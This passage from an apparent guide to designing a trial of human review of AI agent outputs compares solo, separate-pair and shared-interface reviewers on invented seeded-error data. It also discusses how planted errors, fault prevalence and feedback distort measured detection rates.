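Suppose 15 pairs complete the trial and, to keep the example simple, all the ordinary outputs are sound.

| | One reviewer | Two separate reviewers | Two in the shared interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors found (of 300) | 180 (60%) | 225 (75%) | 201 (67%) |
| Serious errors missed (of 60) | 24 | 15 | 20 |
| False alarms (of 2,700) | 135 (5%) | 216 (8%) | 162 (6%) |
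| d′ | 1.90 | 2.08 | 1.99 |
| Person-hours | 300 | 600 | 600 |
| Reported effort, higher and lower in each pair (1 to 9) | 5.1 (one person) | 5.4 and 4.9 | 5.8 and 4.1 |

Pairs using the shared interface found 21 more errors than one person working alone, but two people who never spoke found 45 more in the same number of hours as the team. The second person accounts for the improvement, and working together seems to have reduced it. Comparing only the first and last columns would therefore wrongly credit the shared interface.

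Before any discussion, pairs using the shared interface had flagged 213 of the seeded errors, 12 fewer than the separate pairs. The pairs using the shared interface had less time to read, and some people may have relied on their colleague. The gap in reported effort suggests that one member did more of the work. During discussion, the pairs found six more errors but dropped 18 correct flags, which reduced the total to 201.

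Discussion also removed a net 42 false alarms. At half an hour each, that saved 21 hours but let 12 errors through, which is worthwhile only if a missed error does the firm less harm than losing 1.75 hours of work. The shared tool may still be worth keeping, but the team should drop a flag only after someone has checked the evidence.

Adding a second reviewer took about 7.6 additional hours for each extra error found when the pair worked separately, and about 15 when they worked in the shared interface, including the time to clear extra false alarms. If a missed error loses the firm ten hours, a second reviewer saves time only when the two work separately.

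These results are less certain than they look in the table. Allowing for the correlation within pairs, the eight-point gap between the two kinds of pair could be anything from 2 points in favour of the shared interface to 18 points against it. Comparing each pair with itself would narrow that range somewhat. A trial designed to tell 60% from 75% is too small to show whether an eight-point difference is real. That would take about 500 faulty outputs per condition, even if all the verdicts were independent. The firm found no benefit from working together, but it can't conclude that working together does harm.

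### Seeded errors that differ from real ones

People who write seeded errors tend to write obvious ones. In *EduPanel*, the experts caught 29% of the seeded errors when the AI's rating was two points off, 41% at three points and 55% at four. A firm could therefore raise or lower its measured detection rate by changing the size of the errors it seeds.

Testing with easy errors can also understate the value of a second reviewer. In the earlier example of plain and subtle faults, a second independent reviewer raises the detection rate by nine percentage points for plain faults and 21 for subtle ones. A trial with only plain faults would therefore show less than half the benefit of a trial with only subtle ones.

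The trial should include both omissions and wrong facts among its planted errors. Omissions are easy to forget when writing errors, since there is nothing to alter in the finished text. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. Together the systems caught 93, and all seven that they missed were deletions. People may not have the same difficulty with omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, whether the error was an omission or a wrong fact. The best source of errors for the trial is the agent's own past mistakes, because nobody knows how closely invented errors match the ones that agents make.

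Reviewers can also learn what the seeded errors look like. Becker and colleagues had people search for two rare targets, a T among Ls and an O among Qs, and added displays with known targets and feedback. When all the added targets were of one kind, people got better at finding only that kind. In the eye-tracking experiment, people looked first at items that resembled the more frequent added target. If most of the seeded errors on the Monday list involve tax, reviewers will start checking the tax and may neglect the dates. Several people should write the seeded errors, and nobody should tell the reviewers which errors were seeded until the trial is over.

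### When real faults are rare

Raising the share of faulty outputs is the easiest way to shorten the trial. If half of each batch were faulty, 20 seeded errors would need only 40 outputs, and the whole trial would take 300 person-hours instead of 1,500. But people search differently when they expect to find something. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes Wolfe and colleagues' first experiment on this, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

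Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not reliably differ from novices. The shifts were larger in smaller studies, which may mean that some weaker results went unpublished, so the true effect is probably smaller than 1.8.

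If half the outputs in a trial were faulty, the person who reviews alone on Monday could flag outputs as freely as the colleague who catches 80% of the faults. The firm would then expect a detection rate that the reviewer won't reach in ordinary work. The size of this shift could be quite different from that in image search, because reviewing an agent's trace is a different task.

The advantage of two people may not carry over to real work either. According to Becker and colleagues, one study found that having two people search reduced the problem of rare targets, and another found that it did not. The trial should therefore use a fault rate close to the real one, even though that takes longer. Seeded errors also add to the faults already there. If 10% of the 180 ordinary outputs in a batch are faulty, adding 20 seeded errors brings the share to 19%.

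Seeded errors can change how people judge the real work around them. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, where 20% of the unlabelled cell images were cancerous. A third of the images shown were known cases, on which people received feedback. When 50% of the known cases were cancerous instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. This effect would distort the result of a trial, though a firm might want it in routine reviews if missed faults do serious harm.

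Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item made people even more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because most of it confirmed that no target was present. Summaries after a block of items had no reliable effect, though all the evidence on summaries came from one publication. Reviewers should get no feedback until the trial ends. Once routine work resumes, a monthly summary is probably safer than instant feedback.

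The firm can test whether seeded errors are a good substitute for real faults by sending some ordinary outputs through all three conditions, with different reviewers each time, and having an expert check every flag. The firm can then compare how many real faults each condition found, even though it won't know how many every reviewer missed. In the invented result, the pairs in the shared interface found 89% as many seeded errors as the separate pairs did. If they found 26 real faults and the separate pairs found 30, the ratio would be 87%, and the seeded errors would look like a reasonable substitute. If they found only 15, the firm should not rely on the seeded result.
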